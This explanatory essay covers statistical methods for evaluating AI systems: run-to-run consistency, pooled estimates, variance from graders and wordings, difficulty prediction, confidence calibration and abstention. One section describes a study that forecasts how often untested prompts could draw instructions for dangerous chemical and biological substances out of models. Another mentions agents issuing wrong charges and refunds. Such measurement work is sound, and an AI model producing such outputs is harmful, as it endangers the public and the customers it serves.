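Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score, the average of $(2\hat p-1)^2$ over tasks, has a similar bias. Chance errors in the observed success rate $\hat p$ don't cancel after squaring, so with $K$ runs the expected score for a task is

$$(2p-1)^2+\frac{4p(1-p)}{K}.$$

A task that the agent solves exactly half the time should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average. If $S$ is the average score over all tasks, the corrected score is

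$$\frac{KS-1}{K-1}.$$

With five runs, correcting for the biased variance lowers a published score of 0.70 to 0.625. The correction matters for comparisons because the bias raises the scores of inconsistent agents most. Two agents with true scores of 0.50 and 0.90 would appear to score 0.60 and 0.92, which shrinks the gap between them by a fifth. Rabanser and colleagues state that they use the biased variance, so readers can make the correction themselves. It works only for averages. A single task with three successes in five runs has a score of 0.04, and correcting it gives the impossible value of −0.2.

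### What a few runs cannot show

Even perfect formulas can't recover everything from a few runs. The chance of $c$ successes in $K$ runs on a randomly chosen case is

$$\binom{K}{c}\times\text{mean of }p_i^c(1-p_i)^{K-c}.$$

Multiplying this out gives powers of $p_i$ no higher than $K$. The results therefore depend only on the first $K$ *moments* of the success probabilities, meaning the averages of $p_i$, $p_i^2$ and so on up to $p_i^K$. Two sets of cases with the same first $K$ moments can't be told apart from these results, however many cases there are.

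Suppose an evaluator has two pools of cases and runs each case twice. In the first pool, half the cases always succeed and the other half succeed 60% of the time. In the second, one case in 17 always fails and the rest succeed 85% of the time.

| | First pool | Second pool |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two runs succeed | 68% | 68% |
| One of two runs succeeds | 24% | 24% |
| Neither succeeds | 8% | 8% |
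| All of eight runs succeed | 51% | 26% |
| At least one of eight runs succeeds | almost 100% | 94% |

We can't tell these pools apart with two runs per case, though only the second contains hopeless cases. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) uses such pools to prove a general limit. Suppose we sort the true and estimated success probabilities separately from lowest to highest, then average the gaps between values of the same rank. With $K$ runs per case, no method can guarantee an expected average gap below $1/(4K)$, which is 0.05 for five runs.

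A perfect record on one case is also weak evidence. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $q$ gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, about $3/n$ when $n$ is large.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

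Milletarì and Kundu warn that the usual standard error is zero when every run succeeds or every run fails. An evaluator who reports it would be claiming complete certainty about those cases.

Comparing two versions of a model on one case is harder still. With 20 runs each and success rates near 50%, the difference has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so only a gap of at least about 31 points would stand out from chance. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on Li and colleagues' 507 business tasks. The observed success rate rose on 291 tasks and fell on 126, but only 164 of those 417 changes were too large to be easily explained by chance. The average clearly improved, but for most individual tasks the data can't show whether the training helped.

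### Borrowing information from other cases

When each case has only a few runs, results from the other cases can partly make up for the missing data. Tian and colleagues give the example of flipping many coins twice each. If a quarter land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice and half land one of each, then nearly all the coins must be close to fair, since a mixture of biased coins would produce more matching pairs. A coin that landed heads twice is therefore probably fair, even though it landed heads every time.

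The *beta-binomial model* turns this idea into a formula. It assumes that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The curve bunches up in the middle when both are large and piles up at the two ends when both are below 1. An evaluator can fit it from the average score $m$ and the between-case share of the variance, $\rho$:

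$$\alpha+\beta=\frac{1}{\rho}-1,\qquad \alpha=m(\alpha+\beta).$$

The estimated success probability for a case with $c$ successes in $n$ runs is then

$$\frac{\alpha+c}{\alpha+\beta+n}.$$

This pulls each case's own record toward the average, and pulls harder when the cases are alike or the runs are few. The model also gives pass^k for any $k$, even one larger than the number of runs:

$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}k=\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\alpha+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}.$$

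Li and colleagues' data provide a check on the formula. The average and the variance split give $\alpha+\beta\approx0.17$ for GPT-6 Astra and about 1.12 for Kimi-K3. With these values, the formula predicts that GPT-6 Astra would succeed all 20 times on 46% of the tasks and Kimi-K3 on 16%. The actual figures were 47% and 18%.

The fitted models also change how to interpret a perfect record. After 20 successes in 20 runs, the estimated failure rate on a task is 0.4% for GPT-6 Astra but 2.3% for Kimi-K3, because Kimi-K3 has many more tasks that it usually but not always completes. With a uniform prior, which sets $\alpha=\beta=1$ without using data from the other cases, the estimate would be 4.5% for both models. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) also recommends Bayesian estimates with intervals.

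Statistical software can fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ more efficiently by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed counts most probable. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) does this to predict pass@k. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, allow a mixture of up to four beta curves and extend the method to pass^k, though a single curve was enough in 95% of their fits. They tested it on mathematics and science questions that models had answered 80 times each. When only ten of those runs were used to predict pass^60, the shortcut was off by 12 points on average and the pooled model by 5. The unbiased formulas were more accurate when there were at least $k$ runs, and Tironi and colleagues recommend them in that case.

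Pooling needs many cases to work well. With five runs per question, the pooled model's average error was 1.4 points on a set of 3,600 questions but 5 to 7 points on tests with 30 to 53 problems. Pooling also treats the cases as interchangeable. If a system handles hotel bookings well and insurance claims badly, pooling them will make a claim that succeeded by luck in a few runs look safer than it is. Fitting the two groups separately avoids this but leaves fewer cases in each.

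### These questions or questions like them

An evaluator also has to decide whether the average should measure accuracy on the benchmark's own questions or on the wider pool of similar questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call these *benchmark accuracy* and *generalized accuracy* in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST. Running the same questions more times can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as needed, but it does little for the estimate of generalized accuracy because it adds no new questions.

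GPT-6 Astra's score on the business tasks has a standard error of about 2 points as a measure of generalized accuracy, but about 0.2 points as a measure of accuracy on those 507 tasks alone. Some leaderboards report only the smaller kind of error. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, reports intervals that reflect only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software around each model, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

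Keller and colleagues recommend a *generalized linear mixed model*. In its simplest form, such a model gives system $j$ an ability $a_j$ and question $i$ a difficulty $b_i$, and sets

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=a_j-b_i.$$

The model treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. A wide curve means that success varies greatly from question to question. The variation that remains on a single question is within-case variation. The fitted model therefore splits the variance as repeated runs do, while using every system's results to estimate how hard each question is.

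Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks. According to NIST, the accuracy estimates were similar to simple averages, but the intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, chemistry had the highest estimated difficulty for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulties. The extra precision depends on assumptions about the shape of the data, though the method offers some ways to check them.

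### Crossing cases, wordings, graders and runs

A *crossed design* uses every wording on every case and has every grader score every answer, so an evaluator can measure how much the wording and the grader matter. Repeated runs of one prompt, scored by one grader, can't show this. If each case had its own wording and its own grader, the evaluator couldn't tell a hard case from a harsh grader.

Messing's method, which the paper calls *total evaluation error*, fits a mixed model to the results of such a design. Each score is a sum of effects for the case, the wording, the grader and each pair of these, plus whatever remains. With $N$ cases, $V$ wordings, $G$ graders and $R$ runs, and leaving out temperature, the variance of the average score is

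$$\frac{\sigma^2_{c}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{w}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{g}}{G}+\frac{\sigma^2_{cw}}{NV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{cg}}{NG}+\frac{\sigma^2_{wg}}{VG}+\frac{\sigma^2_{e}}{NVG}+\frac{\sigma^2_{r}}{NVGR}.$$

The subscripts stand for case, wording and grader. The subscript $cg$, for example, marks the variation that arises when a grader is harsher on some cases than on others. The last two terms are unexplained differences between combinations and noise from run to run. Adding cases does not reduce the second and third terms, so a large benchmark with one grader precisely measures only that grader's opinion.

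Messing applied the method to AILuminate, a test of whether models' answers are safe, using 141 answers graded by three language models. The table compares the shares of the variance of the average score with those for MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no grader because it has an answer key.

| Source of variance | Safety test | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of grader | 43.8% | none |
| Graders differing by case | 16.7% | none |
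| Graders differing by wording | 12.4% | none |
| Differences between cases within a category | 20.8% | 72.2% |
| Differences between categories | under 5% | 7.7% |
| Tested models differing in general | not separated | 6.7% |
| Tested models differing by case | not separated | 10.5% |
| All effects of wording | small, apart from the grader effect above | 2.7% |

The safety figures come from only three graders, so they are a rough guide to how much graders differ in general. A single odd grader doesn't explain them, though, because the three grader-related terms made up 73% of the variance, and between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one grader. The small share for wording on MMLU also depends on what counts as a rewording. One version of the prompt didn't ask for a letter, and many answers ended before giving one. Messing excluded that version, but including it and counting those answers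 as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70%.

In the safety test, run-to-run noise was a large component of the variance for a single item but contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average. This is because, with 141 cases, five wordings, three graders and eight runs, the formula divides the noise term by 16,920 but the differences between cases by only 141. Even if the noise were two and a half times as large as the differences between cases, it would make up about 0.4% of the total.

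Repeating runs is nearly a waste of money for an evaluator who wants only the average. Messing estimates that using three wordings and three graders instead of one of each would cut the standard error of the safety score by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight runs would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

That advice is wrong when the target is a single case's success rate. There is then only one case to average over, so each $N$ in the formula becomes 1 and the noise is divided by $VGR$ alone. Runs that hardly affect the average can therefore determine how precisely that case's rate is known. The number of runs needed also varies by case. In Messing's safety data, the noise variance ranged from 0.001 for specialized advice to 0.033 for sex crimes. For yes-or-no verdicts, this means two repeats would disagree 0.2% and 6.6% of the time,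 respectively.

### Scoring the worst of several answers

Many medical tests award partial credit, so "all $k$ runs succeed" has no direct meaning. The equivalent is *worst-of-k*, the average of the lowest score among $k$ answers. It equals pass^k when every score is 0 or 1. To estimate it without bias from $n$ answers, sort the scores from lowest, $s_1$, to highest, $s_n$, and compute

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n-k+1}s_j\,\frac{\binom{n-j}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

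The fraction is the chance that $s_j$ is the lowest of $k$ scores picked at random. Five answers that score 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have a mean of 0.64 but a worst-of-2 of 0.48.

HealthBench, an OpenAI test with 5,000 health conversations, made this kind of scoring familiar in medicine. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower than the average. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, ran 60 cases ten times each and scored them the same way. A medical model from Medlinker, where some of the researchers work, ranked first. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026), worst-of-k scores fell steadily as $k$ rose from 1 to 10. They fell least on multiple-choice questions and most in conversations with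 several turns, where a model can fail to ask for information or lose track of what the patient has said.

Worst-of-k is more sensitive to grading errors than an average is, because the lowest score often belongs to an answer the grader marked too harshly. If the grader's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, worst-of-10 will be about 8 points below the mean even when all ten answers are equally good. Grading some answers twice would show how much of the drop comes from the grader.

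### Ranges for a model that nobody can refit

The clinical measures can also describe a language model's results. An evaluator could run one case under many reasonable wordings or settings, find the success rate under each, and report the 95% range of those rates. If a company uses a system only for cases on which it succeeds at least 90% of the time, the decision uncertainty is the share of wordings or settings that meet that threshold or the share that miss it, whichever is smaller. A case that meets the threshold under 16 of 20 wordings and misses it under 4 has a decision uncertainty of 4/20, or 0.2.

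Unlike the clinical risk estimates, a language model's observed success rates contain noise from reruns. Even if the true rate were exactly 80% under every wording, the observed rates from ten runs of each would range from about 50% to 100%. The evaluator must therefore subtract the expected noise from the variance between wordings, as in the earlier split, or use a pooled model.

The comparison doesn't hold for between-model variation. Barreñada and colleagues could fit 59,400 models for each training size because each fit took little compute. Nobody can train a frontier language model thousands of times to see how its answer to one question would vary between training runs. A company that trains its own small model might manage a few repeats, but that is too few to estimate a 95% range.

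Running the existing model more often does not fill this gap. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that repeated queries to one model reduce noise but don't add independent respondents, and that an evaluator may have only tens or hundreds of distinct models to compare. Those models are also a poor substitute for retraining because they differ in size, age and purpose. The spread of their answers therefore reflects both real differences in ability and the arbitrary differences that the clinical studies aimed to measure.

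Some language models provide the probability they assign to each option in a multiple-choice question. If such a model answers immediately, one query can give $p_i$ directly, whereas estimating it from right-or-wrong scores would take hundreds of runs. Takayama and Shimizu note that many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, and that they aren't directly available when a model reasons before it answers.

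### A design for 200 cases

Suppose a company wants to test a model that drafts replies to customers, and has 200 past requests with agreed standards for a good reply. It expects the model to succeed about 80% of the time, which makes the total variance 0.16. For illustration, assume that 0.08 of this comes from differences between cases, 0.02 from some cases being easier in one wording than another, and 0.06 from noise between runs. The table compares possible designs without accounting for graders. The first design would require 3,800 more requests.

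| Cases | Wordings | Runs of each | Replies | Standard error of the average | Typical standard error for one case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.6 points | 28 points |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 2.8 points | 28 points |
| 200 | 4 | 1 | 800 | 2.2 points | 14 points |
| 200 | 1 | 20 | 4,000 | 2.3 points | 15 points |
| 200 | 4 | 5 | 4,000 | 2.1 points | 9 points |

With a budget of 4,000 replies, the best design for measuring the average is the worst for measuring individual cases. Running one wording 20 times per case is also a poor choice, because it measures only that wording. The company should use four wordings and run each five times. This gives 20 replies per case, as many as Li and colleagues collected and twice as many as *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which used 10 runs on each of 500 tasks.

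It could proceed in three stages:

1. **A pilot on 30 cases**, with four wordings, two runs and three graders. People check that the wordings ask for the same thing and compare the graders with human judgments. If the graders disagree far more than the runs do, the company should fix the grading instructions before spending more.
2. **The main test on all 200 cases**, with four wordings and five runs. One grader scores all 4,000 replies. The other two score only the first reply to each wording of each case, which is enough to measure how graders differ. All three then score one reply per case a second time.
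3. **A follow-up on ten cases** where a mistake would be especially costly, with 300 runs each. If none fails, the failure rate on that case is probably below 1%.

| Stage | Replies | Gradings | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 240 | 720 | 960 |
| Main test | 4,000 | 6,200 | 10,200 |
| Follow-up | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Total | 7,240 | 9,920 | 17,160 |

The follow-up uses more than a third of the calls on a twentieth of the cases, so the company should choose those cases carefully. For an agent, one reply may involve dozens of calls, and the replies would then cost far more than the grading. The company should also decide in advance how to count technical breakdowns. Li and colleagues count them as failures. That is fair from the point of view of a customer who gets no answer, but it makes the model look less consistent than its answers are.

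The main test can measure how much variation rewording adds beyond what reruns alone would produce, which the rewording studies left unresolved. Each case yields 40 pairs of replies to the same wording and 150 pairs to different wordings. With the variances assumed here, 12% of the same-wording pairs and 16% of the different-wording pairs would disagree, so rewording would add 4 percentage points.

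If the company picks follow-up cases because the model did badly on them in the main test, it should judge those cases only by the new runs. Some of the worst results will have been bad luck, and including the old runs would make the model's performance on those cases look worse than it is.

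## What test results can say about a new case

A company that collects 20 replies to each of 200 past requests learns a lot about those requests, but its next customer will ask something different. If new requests come from the same pool, the average success rate is a fair forecast for a randomly chosen one. But the average doesn't show whether a particular new request is easy or hard for the model. The company needs evidence for that from the request itself or from how the model responds to it.

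### Estimating how hard a case is

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed to analyze exams, uses abilities and difficulties in the same way as the mixed model that Keller and colleagues recommend. Its simplest formula is

$$P(\text{correct})=\text{logistic}(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty}),\qquad \text{logistic}(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A system with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty −1, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. On a test with equal numbers of all three, it would average 50%, which matches its chance of success on only a third of the questions.

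The formula assumes that one number, ability, is enough to describe a system and one number, difficulty, is enough to describe a question. The order of difficulty must then be the same for every system, and a more able system must have a better chance on every question. The formula also assumes that a system's results on different questions are independent, given its ability and the questions' difficulties. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) uses a common extension that gives each question a second number for how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. This number would be low for a question whose answer had leaked into many models' training data, because weak models would get it right too.

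In either version, a question's difficulty is estimated from the results of systems that have tried it. No system has tried the next customer's request, so someone has to predict its difficulty from its content.

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) do this for coding agents. They first estimate task difficulties from published results on four benchmarks. Then they fit a regression that predicts a task's difficulty from the problem description, the surrounding code, the reference solution and the tests that check it. For a new task, they put the predicted difficulty into the formula. On all four benchmarks, this method predicted success better than each agent's average did. But a programmer with a new bug has no reference solution yet, so the full method is more useful to people who write benchmarks than to people who use agents.

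### Predictors that read the question

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single difficulty score with 18 separate demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and how unusual the question is. GPT-4o follows a written rubric to rate each question from 0 to 5 or more on each demand, and also rates how hard the answer is to guess. The resulting collection, ADeLe, has 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models on it and, for each one, trained a random forest to predict that model's success on a question from the 19 ratings.

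They also summarize each model's abilities on the same scales, where an ability of 4 means solving about half of the questions at level 4. One small reasoning model has a quantitative reasoning ability of 4.5. It solved 90.5% of GSM8K's arithmetic problems, which typically demand level 2, but only 13.3% of a set of olympiad problems at around level 4 or 5.

The table shows how well the random forests predicted success on individual questions. The AUROC measures how well the forests ranked questions the model got right above those it got wrong. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

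| Questions to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Any, using only the model's average score | 0.50 | low only on familiar questions |

In a preprint a year earlier, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) reported that the drop on new benchmarks was mostly in reasoning models, whose AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11. They attribute the drop to a shortage of very hard questions and to combinations of demands that the training questions don't cover. Today's leading models are all much stronger than the 15 they tested, so the shortage is probably worse now.

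Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) got much less encouraging results in *PredictaBoard*. They trained simple predictors for 41 models, using the text of questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Most predictors performed close to chance, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7.

The mix of questions probably explains much of the difference. Another predictor that Zhou and colleagues tried, which used only a simple numerical summary of each question's text, reached 0.81 on familiar tasks. ADeLe combines benchmarks of very different difficulty. GPT-4o scored 98.9% on its date arithmetic and 27.2% on its chemistry, so a predictor can do well just by identifying which benchmark a question comes from. That helps a company with very mixed requests more than it helps a chemist who wants to know which of her questions the model will get wrong.

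Pacchiardi and colleagues also measure how useful a predictor is in practice. A user sets a limit on errors, and the predictor rejects the riskiest questions until the error rate on the rest is below that limit. The share of questions left is the *predictably valid region*. The best pairs of model and predictor did fairly well with a limit of 20%, which is not very demanding when the best model is already right 75% of the time. The region shrank drastically at 10% and was close to zero for limits below 5%. It was also smaller on an unfamiliar benchmark. People may not do much better, since Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which human participants barely beat random guessing at predicting GPT-4's performance.

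Later work confirms that prediction depends on how familiar the questions are. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (Shang, Tang and He, 2026) distinguishes predicting which models will get a given question right from predicting which questions a given model will get right. Someone using a single model needs the second prediction. The paper's method did both well on new questions of a familiar type. When it was trained on one type of question and tested on another, it could still often rank the models, but its ranking of questions for one model was close to chance. Transfer works better between similar tests. In *Beyond Scores* (2026), a predictive model that used many fine-grained abilities had a mean AUROC of 0.77 to 0.81 when transferred from one mathematics benchmark to another.

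Even a predictor that knew every $p_i$ exactly would make errors, because a system can succeed on a question in one run and fail on it in the next. Its Brier score would be the mean of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the within-case variance. On Li and colleagues' business tasks, that is about 0.04 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.13 for Kimi-K3. A forecaster who always gave the model's average success rate would score 0.24 for either model. GPT-6 Astra's failures are therefore much more predictable in principle than Kimi-K3's. For system A, which has an 80% chance of success on every case, knowing the question doesn't improve the prediction.

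### The system's own confidence

A confidence rating given after an answer can reflect what happened on that run, so it isn't subject to the same limit. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), models rated their confidence before and after solving a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings in mathematics had an AUROC of 0.50 beforehand, no better than chance, and 0.79 afterwards. The improvement was modest for factual recall, where there is less working to base a rating on.

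As with clinical risks, good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose three systems are each right 80% of the time. All three in this table are perfectly calibrated:

| Stated confidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every answer | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 90% on half the answers, 70% on the other half | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 100% on four fifths of the answers, 0% on the rest | 1.00 | 0 |

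The first system's confidence is accurate, but it doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore reports AUROC alongside calibration.

Real models have trouble with both. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between the confidence models expressed in their right and wrong answers. Models also expressed more confidence in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. In one group of wrong answers, their confidence was close to 0% for the user's version and up to 60% for their own. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Asking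 models to rate their own effort and ability may help. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), these ratings predicted success better than stated confidence did, especially on harder tasks.

### What it costs to abstain

A system with informative confidence can decline to answer when it is unsure, but it may also withhold correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) estimates how many. In published studies of factual questions, the AUROC of models' confidence is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and must reduce this to 5%. The model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.71, and about 28% with an AUROC of 0.85.

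The 5% appears to be a share of all questions, including those the model declines. If so, 1,000 questions would give the following results.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 750 | 250 | 0 | 25% |
| Abstains, AUROC 0.71 | 360 | 50 | 590 | 12% |
| Abstains, AUROC 0.85 | 540 | 50 | 410 | 8% |

At the lower AUROC, the model leaves more than half of the questions unanswered, and each answer it does give still has a one in eight chance of being wrong. Yona and colleagues calculate that the loss of correct answers becomes negligible only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, well above what any method they found achieves on questions that depend on knowledge.

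Yona and colleagues would prefer models to give uncertain answers with a suitable warning. They propose that "I am confident" should mean the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might contradict itself. This goal is more achievable because an evaluator can check it by repeating the question, without knowing the right answer. The warnings would alert users to most of the failures of a system like A, but would not help with system B, which gives the same wrong answer every time in a fifth of its cases. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge can fix them.

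### Rare failures in a large deployment

Some failures are serious enough that even one is too many. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 0.8% of runs on a safety test with 25 equally weighted scenarios. It might break the rule 0.8% of the time in every scenario, or 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a company whose work resembles that one scenario would see violations 25 times as often as the average. If the agent has millions of users, one of them will probably also create a situation worse than any of the 25 tested.

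Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst untested prompt will be from the worst ones in a small test. For each prompt, they measure the probability $q$ that the model produces a particular harmful output. This can be one in a million, which a few runs would almost certainly miss but which they can calculate from the model's token probabilities. They then proceed as follows:

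1. Take the ten prompts with the highest $q$ in the test and convert each to a score, $-\ln(-\ln q)$.
2. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare such prompts are. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score counts as one in 1,000, the second highest as one in 500, and so on.
3. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in the deployment.

If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches, the straight line means that

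$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

for some constants $C$ and $k$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect this pattern for many distributions, though not all.

For example, suppose $-\ln Q$ is 16 for one prompt in 100 and halves each time prompts become ten times rarer.

| Rarity of the prompt | Chance of a harmful output |
|---|---|
| One in 100 | 1 in 9 million |
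| One in 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| One in 10,000 | 1 in 55 |
| One in 100,000 | 1 in 7 |

A test that ran 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly find nothing, but a deployment with 100,000 prompts would include on average about one that works at least once in seven tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that asked Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all the test and deployment sizes they tried. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

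The average error, though, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on geometric average. A forecast like this is better for deciding where to look for problems than for certifying that a model is safe.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which leaves out other ways to give the same instructions. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 complete answers to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a keyword. Their predictions of whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases. But this took at least a million answers, and outsiders who can't see a commercial model's token probabilities would have to pay for similar sampling.

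The deployments in the study were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, but popular models receive billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues think the line can extend that far, but haven't checked. They also assume the test prompts come from the same source as the deployment prompts. An attacker who learns from each failed attempt breaks that assumption, as does an ordinary user who finds a new use for the model.

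### Publishing results for each case and run

These methods require results for individual test cases, so nobody can apply them to a published average alone. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Burnell and colleagues called on AI researchers to report results in more detail, including the result on each test case. Pacchiardi and colleagues followed that recommendation when they released PredictaBoard, and their predictors relied on case-level results that other people had released.

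Results for each case can also reveal mistakes in the test. On most questions, stronger models agree with the answer key more often than weaker ones. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used results from 114 models to look for the opposite pattern among about 21,000 questions. A strong model reviewed the 200 most suspicious questions and judged the answer key wrong for 95% of them. Land and Bikel note that Every Eval Ever, a 2026 project that collects evaluation results in a common format, accepts results for individual questions as well as whole benchmarks.

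The Stanford AIMS Lab's measurement database presents results on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a difficult test of expert knowledge, as a grid of 19 systems and 1,792 questions. Only 39% of the cells are filled, each with a single mark of correct or incorrect. This is enough to estimate which questions are hard, but not to tell whether a system would fail the same question again.

NIST's draft guidance on benchmark tests, AI 800-2, suggests that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on Rabanser and colleagues' research on agents, asks NIST to also include how much each task's result varies from run to run. It also recommends making repeated runs a basic requirement, recording the agent's stated confidence, and releasing full transcripts. Rabanser and colleagues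 found the wrong charges and refunds in transcripts, not in the final scores. NIST's guidance is voluntary, so evaluators could ignore these recommendations even if NIST adopts them all.

One objection is that publishing test questions lets developers train on them, deliberately or by accident. To prevent this, the Stanford database replaces the text of the exam's questions with identifiers. But it still displays correct answers and models' responses, and some responses repeat parts of the question. Publishing only identifiers and marks would be safer. Evaluators could add ratings like ADeLe's so that others could still study what makes a question hard without seeing it.

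Privacy is a harder problem when the cases are patients or real conversations. Removing names may not be enough, because a rare combination of characteristics can identify someone. Patients with rare combinations also tend to have the least stable risk estimates, so leaving them out would hide some of the variation that matters most. A hospital could instead let approved researchers analyze the records under supervision and publish results only for groups large enough to protect individuals.

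Cost is a good reason not to require many runs, but evaluators can still publish the results of runs they have already done. Ge and colleagues cite a cost of $350 to $500 for an average agent to attempt SWE-bench Verified once, so 20 runs would cost $7,000 to $10,000. Anyone who reports a score on that test has already recorded which of the 500 tasks the agent solved, and releasing the list costs almost nothing. Yet Ge and colleagues found that many major agent benchmarks do not make these results public, so other researchers have to pay to repeat the runs.
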